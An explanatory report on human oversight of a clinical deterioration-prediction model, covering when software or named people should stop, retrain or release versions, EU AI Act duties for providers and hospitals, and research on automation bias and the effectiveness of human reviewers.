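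Software can perform tasks and apply a decision someone has already made. If it releases every candidate with a sensitivity above 77%, the person who chose 77% has in effect decided which future versions to release. Because software can't answer to a board or pay damages, *Dynamic Oculomics for Diagnostic Monitoring*, a paper on tracking disease through eye scans, rejects assigning responsibility to "the system" and asks for named people to handle review, communication, escalation and closure.

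Public authorities enforce the duties in the AI Act, but a patient who wants compensation usually has to rely on other law. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive of 2024 treats software as a product, so a manufacturer can be liable for a defect even if it wasn't careless. Under negligence law, liability depends on who failed to take reasonable care. *Responsibility and Regulation* (McGarry, Crabtree and colleagues, 2024) cites an argument by Smith and Fotheringham that software developers and clinicians should share this duty of care. That seems fair where both could have prevented the harm, but a nurse can't allow for a new version's weakness in kidney patients if nobody has told her about it.

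### A rule for dividing decisions

Paul and Nandy's three modes of review depend on how risky and how reversible an action is. How soon a person could respond and how good the evidence is also matter. Software should act alone when the expected harm from waiting for a person is greater than the expected harm from a mistaken action, and all four factors affect that comparison.

Severity sets the size of both harms. Reversibility determines how much damage remains after someone corrects a mistake. The time available determines how much harm builds up before a person can respond, and the quality of the evidence determines how likely the software is to be wrong. The comparison assumes that the person would decide better than the software. Waiting for an on-call engineer achieves nothing if the engineer sees only the figure that triggered the alarm and always agrees with it.

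| Decision on the ward | Harm if mistaken | Reversible? | Time available | Evidence | Who should decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop the model after an obvious fault, such as no laboratory values arriving | Nurses lose a working tool | Yes, within minutes | Little | Nearly certain | Software, at once |
| Stop the model after a statistical alarm | The same | Yes, except for patients missed meanwhile | Hours | Often wrong | An on-call person |
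| Move the threshold | More missed patients or more false alarms | Yes, for future patients | Days | Good for totals | A senior doctor, within the range the provider has tested |
| Start a retraining | Wasted work | Yes | Weeks | Weak evidence is enough | Software, but a person approves the labelling |
| Release a version | A worse formula for every patient | Yes, for future patients | Days or weeks | Incomplete for small groups | A named approver |

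Moving a threshold needs a person because it involves a value judgement. A data scientist at a device manufacturer told McGarry and colleagues that a missed case may matter less than expected when the disease progresses slowly and the patient returns every year, while a false positive leads to an unnecessary referral. On the ward, a missed patient may die within hours. Software can calculate how many extra false alarms a lower threshold would cause, but the doctors and nurses have to decide whether catching more patients is worth those alarms.

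Starting a retraining does not affect patients, because the candidate model stays on a test server, but it can waste a lot of work. If a doctor needs ten minutes to label each of 500 records, labelling takes 83 hours, so someone should confirm the diagnosis of the model's problem before labelling begins.

Delaying a release does little harm. If a new version catches 42 deteriorating patients a week instead of 40, delaying it by a day means missing 0.3 more patients on average. A faulty version could miss far more, and there will often be too little test data on small groups to decide a release by a fixed rule.

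### When software may stop the model alone

There is a good case for letting software stop a model without human approval while requiring a person to approve every release. Stopping a model returns ward staff to a familiar way of working, whereas a release exposes patients to a formula that nobody has used on them. The same reasoning supports automatic rollback if the old version still works with today's inputs.

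The main objection is that stopping the model can also harm patients. Suppose nurses using a conventional score would catch 30 of the 50 patients who deteriorate each week, while the model catches 40 when it works and 20 when it is broken. Stopping it would then prevent ten misses a week if the fault is real, but cause ten more if the alarm is false.

More generally, let *N* be the number of patients the working model catches, *B* the number the broken model catches and *F* the number nurses catch without it. Counting only missed patients, stopping is right when the probability of a real fault is greater than

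(*N* − *F*) / (*N* − *B*)

On the ward, this is 10/20, or 50%. If the nurses could catch 38 patients without the model, a 10% probability of a fault would be enough to justify stopping it. If they could catch only 15, stopping it would do harm even if the fault were certain, because the broken model would still be better than no model.

Often, fewer than half of a statistical test's alarms signal a real fault. Suppose a serious fault is present in 2% of weeks, and a weekly test detects 80% of these faults but gives a false alarm in 5% of normal weeks. Over 1,000 weeks, the test produces 16 correct alarms and 49 false ones, so only about a quarter of the alarms are correct. Stopping the model automatically after each alarm would lead to about five more missed patients per week of stoppage than leaving it on.

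Having an engineer on call usually makes automatic stopping unnecessary. If the engineer responds within an hour, a real fault leads to an average of 0.06 extra missed patients before the response. A needless automatic stop from 6 p.m. on Friday to 8 a.m. on Monday leads to 3.7 extra missed patients. Automatic stopping is much easier to justify when the evidence of a fault is nearly conclusive, nobody is available, or harm builds up within minutes.

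The hospital also needs a working alternative for when the model stops automatically. A stopped model looks the same to a nurse as one that finds nobody in danger, so the software has to notify nurses that it has stopped. Nurses who have relied on alerts for years may also catch fewer than 30 patients without them, and the hospital can only find out by having them practise without alerts.

*Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare Administration and Clinical Informatics* recommends that hospitals review, recalibrate, retrain, restrict or withdraw a degraded system, depending on the risk. *Application of artificial intelligence in hepatology* adds that the monitoring plan should specify thresholds, responsible staff and actions in advance. The ward's plan should also state how many patients its nurses identify without the model, because the right response depends on that number.

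### What the AI Act requires of each side

Article 16 of the AI Act lists 12 duties for providers of high-risk systems, as reproduced in Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*. The European Commission's *Article 20* page gives the rules on correcting faults, and the European Commission's *Article 26* page gives the deployer's duties. For the ward, the main ones are these:

| Matter | Provider: the software company | Deployer: the hospital |
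|---|---|---|
| Conformity | Meets the requirements, completes the conformity assessment and signs the EU declaration | Uses the system according to its instructions |
| Organisation | Runs a quality management system | Assigns human oversight to suitable people |
| Data | Demonstrates conformity to an authority on request | Ensures that the input data it controls are relevant and sufficiently representative |
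| Records | Keeps the documentation and the logs it controls | Keeps the logs it controls for at least six months |
| Faults | Corrects, withdraws, disables or recalls a system that does not conform | Monitors the system, reports risks and serious incidents, and suspends use when the system may present a risk |

If the system presents a risk, the provider must immediately investigate the causes, together with the hospital if the hospital reported the risk. The provider must also inform the authorities and any notified body that issued a certificate. After a serious incident, the hospital must inform the provider first, and then the importer or distributor and the authorities.

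The hospital's duty to suspend use has no express exception for when stopping would do more harm. But the Act takes its definition of risk from EU market surveillance law, and that definition covers only a potential for harm beyond what is reasonable and acceptable for the product's purpose. A hospital could therefore argue that a slightly degraded model that is still better than the alternative does not present such a risk. It should record that reasoning at the time. The provider's power to disable the system creates a similar problem, because Article 20 requires the provider to inform deployers but sets no notice period. The hospital's contract should therefore require the provider to warn it before the alerts stop.

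The people who oversee the system for the hospital need "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". On the ward, competence might mean knowing that a week's sensitivity figure can move several points by chance. Training should cover the weak points of the current version. Authority means being able to switch off the model at night without first finding a manager, and support means having time for the job and a number to call at the provider. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* reports that, when asked for proof, teams often point to an organisational chart and assume that is enough. Training records, a duty rota and a written power to suspend the system would be better evidence.

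The European Union's 2026 amending regulation weakened a related duty, so that under the new Article 4 providers and deployers must support the AI literacy of their staff but need not guarantee any particular level. Article 26 still requires competent overseers for high-risk systems. The Commission can now limit duties that overlap with product law, including those in Articles 20 and 25 but not those in Article 26, so the hospital should not expect this power to reduce its duties.

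### Who has the information

The hospital knows which patients deteriorated and when the laboratory bought its new analyser. The provider knows how the model uses laboratory values and can change it. Neither can easily work out alone that the new analyser is causing the model's errors.

*Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* divides monitoring into three areas and recommends assigning the work through procurement and governance arrangements. Technical monitoring includes drift and error rates. Clinical monitoring includes late diagnoses and how often doctors override the system's output. Organisational monitoring covers staff training and use of the system outside its instructions. A provider can do much of the technical monitoring if it receives the system's inputs, but it depends on the hospital for almost everything in the other two areas.

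A useful contract would require the hospital to send outcome counts every week and to announce changes in equipment or admission rules. It would require the provider to announce new versions, describe their known weaknesses and promise a response time. Pooling results across hospitals also helps to find faults that affect small groups of patients. Ruling out a five-point loss of sensitivity in the ward's kidney patients takes one hospital 35 weeks, but ten similar hospitals could do it together in three and a half weeks.

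A third company can widen the gap. Suppose the provider uses another company's language model to turn nurses' notes into inputs for the ward model. If the supplier updates the language model, the inputs may change even though neither the hospital nor the provider has changed anything. Article 25(4) requires the provider and the supplier to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help that the provider needs to comply. The July amendment added AI models to the supplies covered. Suppliers of free and open-source components are exempt, unless the component is a general-purpose AI model.

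Under Article 25, a company that puts its own name on a high-risk system, or changes it substantially, can take over the provider's duties. The amended text requires the original provider to hand over sufficient technical documentation, explain known limitations and failure modes, and give targeted access for testing. The original provider is exempt from these requirements if it clearly specified that its system must not be changed into a high-risk one. Duties to share information are also subject to trade secret protection, which will probably cause disputes over how much access is enough.

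The gap is smallest when a hospital builds its own model, because the outcomes, the model and the staff are in one place. But the hospital has no outside customer who might complain, so it needs an independent check within its own organisation. RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models* describes a proposal by Scott Gottlieb, a former head of the FDA, for the US Congress to create separate rules for models that academic medical centres both develop and use. The rules would treat these models neither as commercial devices nor as unregulated tools.

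### Roles in one retraining cycle

The table applies when the provider retrains the ward model and hospital doctors help with the labels. The hospital also needs its own senior owner, who decides whether to keep using the system.

| Role | Work during the cycle | What the role can decide |
|---|---|---|
| Domain expert, here a ward doctor | Labels records and reads the notes of patients whom only the old version caught | Whether each label is right |
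| Engineer | Diagnoses the fault, fits the candidate and runs the first tests | Whether to submit the candidate |
| Quality manager | Checks that the team followed its procedure and whether the existing conformity assessment still covers the change | Whether the file is complete |
| Independent validator | Repeats the main tests on fresh data and looks for weak groups | Whether the evidence supports the engineer's claims |
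| Senior owner | Weighs the remaining risk and answers to the board for the result | Whether to release the version |

The senior owner should have to record a reason for overruling the validator. Otherwise the validator only gives advice, which a manager with a release date to meet can ignore.

The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) uses a comparable scheme for general-purpose AI models, with separate roles for risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. At the ward's provider, the board would oversee the risk, the senior owner would own it, the quality manager would provide support and monitoring, and the validator or an auditor would provide assurance. The code also requires companies to give the people in these roles enough staff, money, information and computing power. The validator, for example, can't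 repeat a test without the data and a machine to run it on.

A small company may have only three people for the five roles. The engineer can reasonably help the quality manager with the records, but should not validate their own candidate model. The doctors who label the training records should not also label the test records.

### Developers and validators in banks

Banks have separated these roles for longer than hospitals have. Under the Federal Reserve's *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), validators were generally to be people who had not developed or used the model and had no stake in whether it passed. Developers could do some of the validation work if an independent party reviewed it critically and did further checks. Banks were to review every model at least once a year. The guiding idea was "effective challenge", meaning criticism from informed people with the incentives,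 competence and influence to get a model changed.

On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other regulators replaced this guidance with the *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The new guidance keeps effective challenge, including the expectation that reviewers have expertise, sufficient independence and enough standing to bring about changes. But it bases the quality of validation on the rigour of the review "rather than on organizational structure", and it drops the yearly minimum. A bank with an urgent business need may use a model before validation is complete if it informs the people concerned and adds controls such as limits on use. Internal auditors should evaluate the whole process without repeating the validators' work.

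The new text is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets and does not cover generative or agentic AI. It isn't binding. Regulators won't issue supervisory criticism to a bank solely for not following it, but they can still act against unsafe practices or breaches of law.

Judging reviews by their rigour, instead of requiring a separate validator, has some merit, since a separate department can approve everything without reading it. But an outsider can check from a few documents whether the engineer and the validator are different people, while judging rigour takes expertise and time. A company under pressure to release will also find it easier to convince itself that a review was rigorous than that the validator was separate. For the ward model, it would be sensible to keep the older separation rule as a minimum and judge rigour as well. A small provider could meet that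 rule by hiring an outside statistician for a few days before each release.

The revised guidance also covers models that a bank buys, sometimes without receiving the code, data or method. The bank should still learn what it can about the model's design, development data and performance, and compare its output with real outcomes. A hospital that buys the ward model is in much the same position.

### Who monitors in practice

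Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues (2025), in *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*, analysed a survey of US hospitals, 71% of which used predictive AI within their electronic record systems in 2024. Among these hospitals, 79% evaluated or monitored at least some models after release, but only 58% did so for all or most of their models. Another 18% answered "don't know", although the survey went to the person who knew most about the hospital's information technology.

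In a survey of hospitals, 74% held more than one group accountable for evaluation. The most common was a dedicated committee or task force (66%), followed by department heads (60%), a senior executive (55%) and IT staff (41%). Chang and colleagues compare this with the three lines of defence in finance, which are front-line operations, risk managers and internal auditors. The comparison may be generous, because those three have different jobs, whereas groups accountable for the same evaluation may each expect another to do it. The survey did not ask who may stop a model.

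Nong and colleagues reached less favourable figures from the 2023 round of the survey. MedTech Dive reports that 65% of hospitals used predictive models and that 61% of those evaluated them on their own data. McDill (2025) reports in *New study analyzes hospitals’ use of AI-assisted predictive tools* that fewer than half checked for bias. For the same year, Chang and colleagues put the share that checked for accuracy at 80% and for bias at 73%, but the shares that checked all or most of their models were only 63% and 44%. The studies probably differ mainly in whether they count hospitals that checked only a few of their models.

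Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias* reports that, in Nong and colleagues' data, local evaluation was more common at hospitals that had built their own models than at those using models from their record system's vendor. Local evaluation was also more common at hospitals with higher profit margins. The lower rate among hospitals using vendor models is worrying because 80% of the hospitals using predictive AI in 2024 had models from their record vendor. Hospitals that can't change a model themselves have the most need to tell its provider when it fails.

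Some large organisations do much more. UPMC, a health system based in Pittsburgh, tests other companies' models on its own de-identified patient data before using them, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Survey*. But these surveys rely on hospitals' own answers, and a hospital can count a brief yearly check of a dashboard as monitoring. Only about half of the hospitals responded in 2024. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a 2026 review, found little direct evidence on live monitoring and concluded that hospitals' capacity for it is uneven.

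### Blame without control

A person named to oversee a system can also become a convenient target for blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, while a human operator may absorb the blame for a failure and so protect the technology and the company behind it. In one of her cases, the loss of Air France flight 447 in 2009, much of the public blame fell on the pilots. The autopilot had disconnected after ice blocked the speed sensors, and they suddenly had to fly a plane whose behaviour they misunderstood.

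Suppose a nurse on the ward dismisses a correct alert and the patient dies. The log will show the nurse's mistake more clearly than the fact that two of every three alerts are false, or that someone else chose the threshold that produces this ratio. McClune (2026), in *AI's human in the loop means you*, makes a related complaint that the AI Act requires a person who can override the system, but that this person gets penalised for doing so.

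One reply to Elish is that removing the named person would make matters worse, because when everyone shares responsibility, nobody may act on an alarm. Another is that the AI Act places its main duties on the provider and the deployer, and appointing a nurse as overseer does not transfer them to her. Both replies are right, but they don't fully answer Elish, because an employer can still discipline the nurse and a patient's family can still sue over her care, whatever the Act requires of the provider and deployer.

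Accountability should match control. Before blaming an overseer, an investigator should check whether that person had the information, skill, time and authority to prevent the harm. A nurse who responds to a model's alerts may be accountable for how she assessed the patient in front of her, but not for the ten patients a week for whom the model raises no alert. An approver who receives a one-page summary 20 minutes before a fixed release time also has little real control, even though they sign the approval.

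Managers also have to accept some mistaken interventions. If the hospital wants its on-call engineer to stop the model whenever a fault is more likely than not, up to half of the stops may be needless even when the engineer judges every case well. If the hospital reprimands the engineer for each needless stop, the engineer will soon learn to leave the model running.

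## Whether human review works

Laws and company procedures rely on human reviewers because people are supposed to catch mistakes that software misses. That expectation has four premises:

1. The reviewer can see what matters.
2. The reviewer can tell good from bad.
3. The reviewer is willing and able to act.
4. The reviewer's errors differ from the machine's.

All four conditions have to hold at once. Patients aren't protected if a doctor spots a faulty version of the ward model but can't stop it, or if an approver has full authority but accepts every test report without question.

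Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, define effective oversight by similar conditions. An overseer must have causal power, meaning that some action available to them would reduce the risk (a stop button that doesn't work does not count). They must have epistemic access, meaning enough knowledge of the risk and the remedy. They must have self-control, which they may lack if they are exhausted or if their job is so dull that their mind wanders. And they must have fitting intentions, meaning that they want to reduce the risk.

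Independence is not on this list, but it can affect one of the conditions, epistemic access. An approver who relies on test data spoiled by a labelling mistake doesn't know that there is a risk. People may discover the mistake only after patients have been harmed. Sterz and colleagues deliberately leave open how much knowledge is "sufficient". Their conditions make a good checklist for designing the approver's job, but they can't be used to predict how many faulty versions the approver will stop.

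Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, is much more pessimistic. He surveyed 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents and found that they rarely cited evidence that oversight works. Most of the research he reviewed suggests that people cannot do what these policies require. London police judged facial recognition matches correct at three times the true rate. Judges in several US jurisdictions often overrode algorithmic advice to release defendants, which raised detention rates. Green also argues that having a human reviewer makes a bad algorithm look safe enough to adopt.

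Sterz and colleagues reply that the evidence is mixed, since operators have caught automated errors in some studies. Green himself cites one such case, in which child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of an algorithm's mistakes. His argument covers only human judgement at the time an algorithm makes a specific prediction. He proposes instead that agencies justify a system in writing, with evidence that any planned oversight works, and submit it for public approval before use. This is human review of a whole system, so it is more like the release gate than a nurse answering alerts. Green's criticism therefore applies more directly to the nurse than to the approver, but his demand for evidence applies to both.

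### Seeing what matters

People who read individual cases can find faults that do not show up in summary figures. *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (2026) describes a language model that grades the explanations a recommendation service gives its users. Each week, people label a sample of the explanations, and software checks whether the model still agrees with them. The weekly reading repeatedly revealed failure patterns that did not show up in the agreement score, and experts then rewrote the labelling guidelines. The paper describes working practice, not an experiment on reviewers, but it is direct evidence that human review can help as part of monitoring.

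Giving reviewers more information helps less reliably. Green cites studies in which explanations made people trust wrong recommendations more, and one in which making a model transparent made its errors harder to detect. But *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites a finding that explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the AI's answer is easier than doing the task alone. A list of the 25 patients whom only the old version caught would probably help the ward's approver more than two pages on why the new version is sound, because a doctor can check the list against the notes.

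### Telling good from bad

*Augmentation or erosion?* reviews an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with suggestions from what the radiologists believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
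|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the experts were wrong more than half the time after a bad suggestion. The product was simulated and its error rate was high, so these percentages don't apply directly to hospitals.

*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) found a smaller effect. Medical experts estimated whether tumour cells made up more than 25% of a tissue sample, then saw an AI estimate and could revise their own. In 560 assessments, they switched to the AI's side of the threshold 67 times. In 29 of these they corrected an error, and in the other 38 they abandoned a correct judgement, which gives an automation bias rate of about 7% of all assessments. That rate understates how often wrong advice misled the experts, because the 560 assessments include those in which the AI was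 right. Time pressure did not change the rate but made the resulting errors larger.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared people at the US Military Academy with the general public. Participants identified an object themselves before seeing advice, and they switched to wrong advice at a rate of 9.0% in one sample and 3.9% in the other. The experiment did not test whether people notice what the AI has missed. On the ward, that would be the ten patients a week who deteriorate without an alert.

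*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated diagnosis study of 223 health professionals. Correct AI advice greatly improved their decisions, while wrong advice made them less accurate than when unaided.

Whether human review helps overall depends on whether the human or the AI is better at the task. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments and measured differences as Hedges' *g*, roughly the number of standard deviations between two averages.

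| Comparison | Difference (*g*) |
|---|---|
| Person with AI, against the person alone | +0.64 |
| Person with AI, against the better of the two alone | −0.23 |
| The same, where the person alone was better than the AI | +0.46 |
| The same, where the AI alone was better than the person | −0.54 |

In one set of experiments, people spotted fake hotel reviews with 55% accuracy, the AI with 73% and the two together with 69%, which was worse than the AI alone. In classifying birds, people were 81% accurate, the AI again 73% and the two together 90%, which was better than either alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to distrust the AI.

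The pattern has held since generative AI arrived. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find and analyse 420 newer papers. People with AI again did better than people alone (+0.53) but worse than whichever did better alone, the person or the AI (−0.35), though only 171 of the 1,955 results allowed the second comparison. Dividing a task between the person and the AI was associated with better results. This association doesn't prove cause, but it supports giving the approver a job that the tests don't already do.

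A reviewer who slightly lowers average accuracy may also still be worth having if they stop the few errors that would kill someone. Gaube and colleagues distinguish synergy, where a person and an AI together outperform either alone, from the more modest aim of detecting errors. The meta-analyses mostly measure average performance, so they can't settle whether reviewers stop those fatal errors.

### The hiring and lending experiment

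Few experiments have tested the kind of oversight the AI Act provides for, with professionals who can overrule a system known to be unfair. The largest comes from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, and Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues describe it in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. First, 528 members of the public in Italy and Germany played the applicants. They added up numbers for five minutes, as a stand-in for work, and decided how much of an invested loan to repay.

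The researchers trained two kinds of model to predict who would do well. The "fair" models used age, education, income and an interview score. The "generic" models also used gender and nationality, and favoured men and, less strongly, Germans.

In the summer of 2023, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals each chose between the applicants in 12 pairs. Of the professionals, 460 had no AI, 474 had the fair AI and 477 had the generic one. Participants saw how much weight the AI gave each characteristic, and the researchers told those with the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. Everyone's pay depended partly on how a chosen applicant had performed.

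| Group | Gender | Nationality |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | Favoured women | Favoured Germans |
| Fair AI | Gender bias disappeared | Bias remained |
| Generic AI | Favoured men | Favoured Germans |

The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair AI than the discriminatory one, and they followed neither closely. Even when the AI graded one applicant two points higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, although most would have earned more by always following the AI. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore call this algorithm aversion, not automation bias. Yet the generic AI's weak influence was enough to turn a preference for women into a preference for men.

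The warning made no visible difference to how far people followed the system, which counts against the premise that reviewers can tell good from bad. The reason is less clear. The paper concludes that people overrode the AI to suit their own preferences, but in its regressions those preferences mattered equally with and without AI. The payments also rewarded accurate predictions and did not punish discrimination.

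Each professional saw one pair at a time, and choosing a man over a woman once does not show discrimination. Someone looking at the totals for all 477 people would easily have noticed the shift. The experiment is therefore a strong argument against relying on individual recruiters to prevent discrimination, and a fairly good one for having an investigator monitor the overall figures. *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), from the Joint Research Centre's EU Policy Lab, similarly recommends continuous monitoring of outcomes, clear rules on when to override, and showing decision-makers data on their own performance.

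### Willing and able to act

Some reviewers have formal authority to override a system but little practical ability to do so. *TechDispatch on human oversight of automated decision-making* (2025), a paper from the European Data Protection Supervisor, describes an algorithm that Polish job centres used from 2014 to 2019 to sort unemployed people into three categories of support. Advisers could change the category, but they had heavy workloads, little training and no clear guidance on when to do so. Some local managers discouraged or forbade changes because they feared scrutiny from their superiors.

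Lacking a real choice can also affect how overseers see their role. In the drone experiment in *Don't blame me* (2026), participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and less causally connected to a crash than participants with a meaningful choice.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels suggested by an AI. They corrected fewer mistakes when a correction took extra work, and also when they had a favourable view of AI. The ward's labeller may also correct fewer mistakes if accepting a suggested label takes one click and changing it means filling in a form.

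Reviewers may put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness, as the hiring and lending professionals did in follow-up interviews. Sterz and colleagues warn that accountability can also backfire, because people who must file a report whenever they override a system may let a doubtful output pass. At the release gate, the provider should therefore ask for a written reason for every acceptance as well as every refusal. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) adds that reviewers are more likely to have good intentions if their job is stimulating and gives them some autonomy.

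Reviewers can also lose skill over time. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described an irony of automation, that the more a system does, the less practice its operator gets for the moment it fails. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* applies this idea and also describes "approval fatigue", in which people who keep granting an AI agent permission stop reading what they approve. The evidence on lost skill is weaker. The paper cites studies of reduced critical thinking and vigilance, and early evidence of lower brain connectivity in people who write essays with AI, but none of this measures how well an experienced reviewer catches errors after years in the job. *Investigating the Potential Effects of Medical AI Systems on Physician Autonomy* treats loss of skill as a long-term risk and not a direct result of using a system, which seems the right level of concern for now.

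### Errors that differ from the machine's

Suppose the ward model's automated tests miss 20 of every 100 harmful versions, and those 20 reach the approver. If the approver checks them independently of the tests and misses half, ten get through. If the approver only reads the test report, which shows nothing wrong with any of them, nearly all 20 get through.

An approver's overall skill matters less than their skill at catching the harmful versions that the tests miss. Suppose the tests catch 80 of 100 harmful versions. An approver who would catch the same 80 working alone adds nothing, but one who would catch only 40 can halve the failures if ten of those 40 are among the 20 that the tests missed.

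Human review and tests are unlikely to be fully independent, because they often rely on the same records. If wrong labels hide ten of the 20 from everybody and the approver catches half of the other ten, 15% of harmful versions get through. An approver can reduce this overlap by reading patients' notes, asking nurses about odd alerts or ordering a test on fresh data, but not by reading the summary more carefully.

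Review can also do harm. Suppose ten of 100 candidate versions are harmful and 90 are good. The tests stop eight of the harmful ones. The approver stops one of the remaining two but wrongly refuses 5% of the good ones, or 4.5 on average. If each good version would have caught two more patients a week and the next candidate arrives a month later, these refusals lead to about 39 missed patients. A harmful version that catches 30 patients a week instead of 40 would take four weeks to cause as many extra misses, and monitoring would probably reveal such a large fall within a week or two, so in this example the approver causes more missed patients than they prevent.

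The result changes if the approver can hold a doubtful version for two days of further checks instead of refusing it. If the checks clear the good versions, the delays cause fewer than three missed patients. An approver should have this option, especially since monitoring could take much longer than two weeks to detect a fault that affects only a small group of patients.

### From single outputs to model versions

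Almost all of these experiments concern single outputs, such as one mammogram or one pair of applicants. No published experiments seem to measure how accurately people judge drift alerts or approve new versions of a model, and any that exist are too few to support an estimate. The approver's miss rate of one half is therefore an assumption.

*Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026) cites interviews in which practitioners say they routinely monitor models, refer problems to people and reverse bad deployments. This establishes that people do this work, but not how well. *Nautilus Compass* (2026) describes a tool that detects when an AI agent drifts from its intended behaviour and asks users to label borderline alerts. Its developers tested this on synthetic alerts and have not yet measured at scale whether users are willing to label alerts.

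The nearest comparison comes from software. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 participants programming tasks with an AI coding agent. The agent's code was sometimes correct, sometimes failed the automatic checks, and sometimes contained a defect that passed them. Participants readily noticed the visible failures. They often missed the defects that passed the checks, while feeling highly confident, because they ran generic checks that could not reveal the problem or misread evidence of it.

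A visible failure can make people more careful. One of the 12 regular AI users whom Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed before the experiment had started checking more after an AI cited an article that didn't exist. The interviews didn't establish whether such care lasts. The experiment was small, and a programming exercise lacks the stakes of a hospital release. Still, someone approving a model also sees work that has passed its tests, and the missed defects suggest that people may not look much further when nothing has visibly failed.

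In some ways the approver has an easier job than these participants. They have days instead of minutes, can ask for more evidence and make perhaps 12 decisions a year, so fatigue should matter less. But they also get little practice. In the example with 100 candidates, only two of the 92 that pass the tests are harmful, so there is a 77% chance that none of the next 12 versions to reach the approver is harmful. A new approver could easily work for two or three years without seeing a harmful version, and learn from experience that approval is always right.

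The theory is not settled either. Sterz and colleagues do not count performance monitoring or engineering decisions as human oversight, so applying their conditions for effective oversight to an approver goes beyond their account. Gaube and colleagues include retraining decisions, but they say researchers do not yet understand what those conditions are.

### Remedies

Asking people to judge a case before they see the AI's output has the best support. *Trusting the Tool* cites evidence that this reduces over-reliance, though Sterz and colleagues note that users like a system less when related methods force them to think a case through first. Judging first suits the ward's labeller, who can read the notes without the scores, but not the nurse, because the alert is meant to save her from assessing all 1,000 patients herself. Before opening the test report, the approver could read a random sample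 of patients' notes or write down what would justify a refusal.

Planted errors show whether a reviewer is paying attention. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* suggests that missing one could lead to a break, a change of task or more training. Sterz and colleagues cite evidence that practice with a system's errors helps people detect them later. Planting false alerts on a live ward would take nurses away from real patients, so the hospital should use a simulation. At the release gate, the provider could block deployment of a deliberately damaged version, then submit it for review.

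Planting a few faulty versions can reveal only very poor review. An approver who catches half of all faulty versions would miss five in a row only 3% of the time, so missing all five is a serious warning. Measuring the catch rate properly takes far more planted versions. An approver who catches ten of 20 could plausibly have a true catch rate anywhere from 27% to 73%.

Rotation and limits on working time address fatigue, which is a bigger problem for people who review outputs all day than for someone who approves one version a month. Rotating approvers can help catch problems that the previous approver missed, but a newcomer may not know that last year's version failed on kidney patients. For approvers, a minimum time for each review is more useful. Reading the notes of 25 patients at ten minutes each takes over four hours, so an approver with a 20-minute slot cannot have read them. A minimum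 shows only that the approver had time to read the notes, because they could leave the file open without reading it.

Companies can also measure reviewers by how long they take and how often they disagree with the system. If review time falls while the approval rate stays the same, reviewers may be paying less attention. The disagreement rate alone is weak evidence of how well people review. Green points out that people's overrides are often wrong, and a perfect approver on the ward would accept all 12 versions in most years. Some official guidance nevertheless treats constant agreement as a sign that a decision is really automated. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* warns that measuring reviewers this way is workplace surveillance, and that people may learn to satisfy the measure instead of reviewing well.

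The European Union paper sensibly suggests that, by default, deployers should treat a system as if it ran by itself when people rely heavily on its recommendations. A provider could apply the same caution to releases by assuming that 20% of harmful versions get through, rather than 10%, until it has measured how many its approver catches.

### Awareness of bias and resistance to it

Under Article 14(4)(b) of the AI Act, overseers must be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, but the article does not expressly require them to resist it. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, see a considerable risk that providers will treat this as a duty to notify, which a paragraph in the manual could satisfy. Green cites research in which automation bias persisted even after training and explicit instructions to verify the system's output, so a nurse who understands the bias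 may still follow a wrong alert.

Laux and Ruschemeier argue for a stricter reading. They think providers must take measures that make the bias less likely, because Article 14 requires oversight to be effective. Such measures fit the article's purpose better than a warning notice does, but the paragraph's wording leaves providers room to disagree.

The duty also falls on the software company, which controls only some of the causes of automation bias. It designs the screen and writes the instructions, but the hospital decides how many patients each nurse has and affects how tired she is at the end of a shift. Article 26, which covers the hospital's choice of overseers, doesn't mention automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier think the two articles can plausibly be read together, which would require the hospital to deal with the causes it controls.

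Proving a breach would be difficult. A nurse who follows one wrong alert may have been biased, or she may have made a reasonable judgement that turned out badly. Showing bias usually takes many decisions with a known right answer for each, and there may be no such answer when the dispute is about fairness. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on experts, who could look at the training material or check from time stamps whether reviewers had time to think. Results from planted errors would be better evidence, because the right answers are known in advance.

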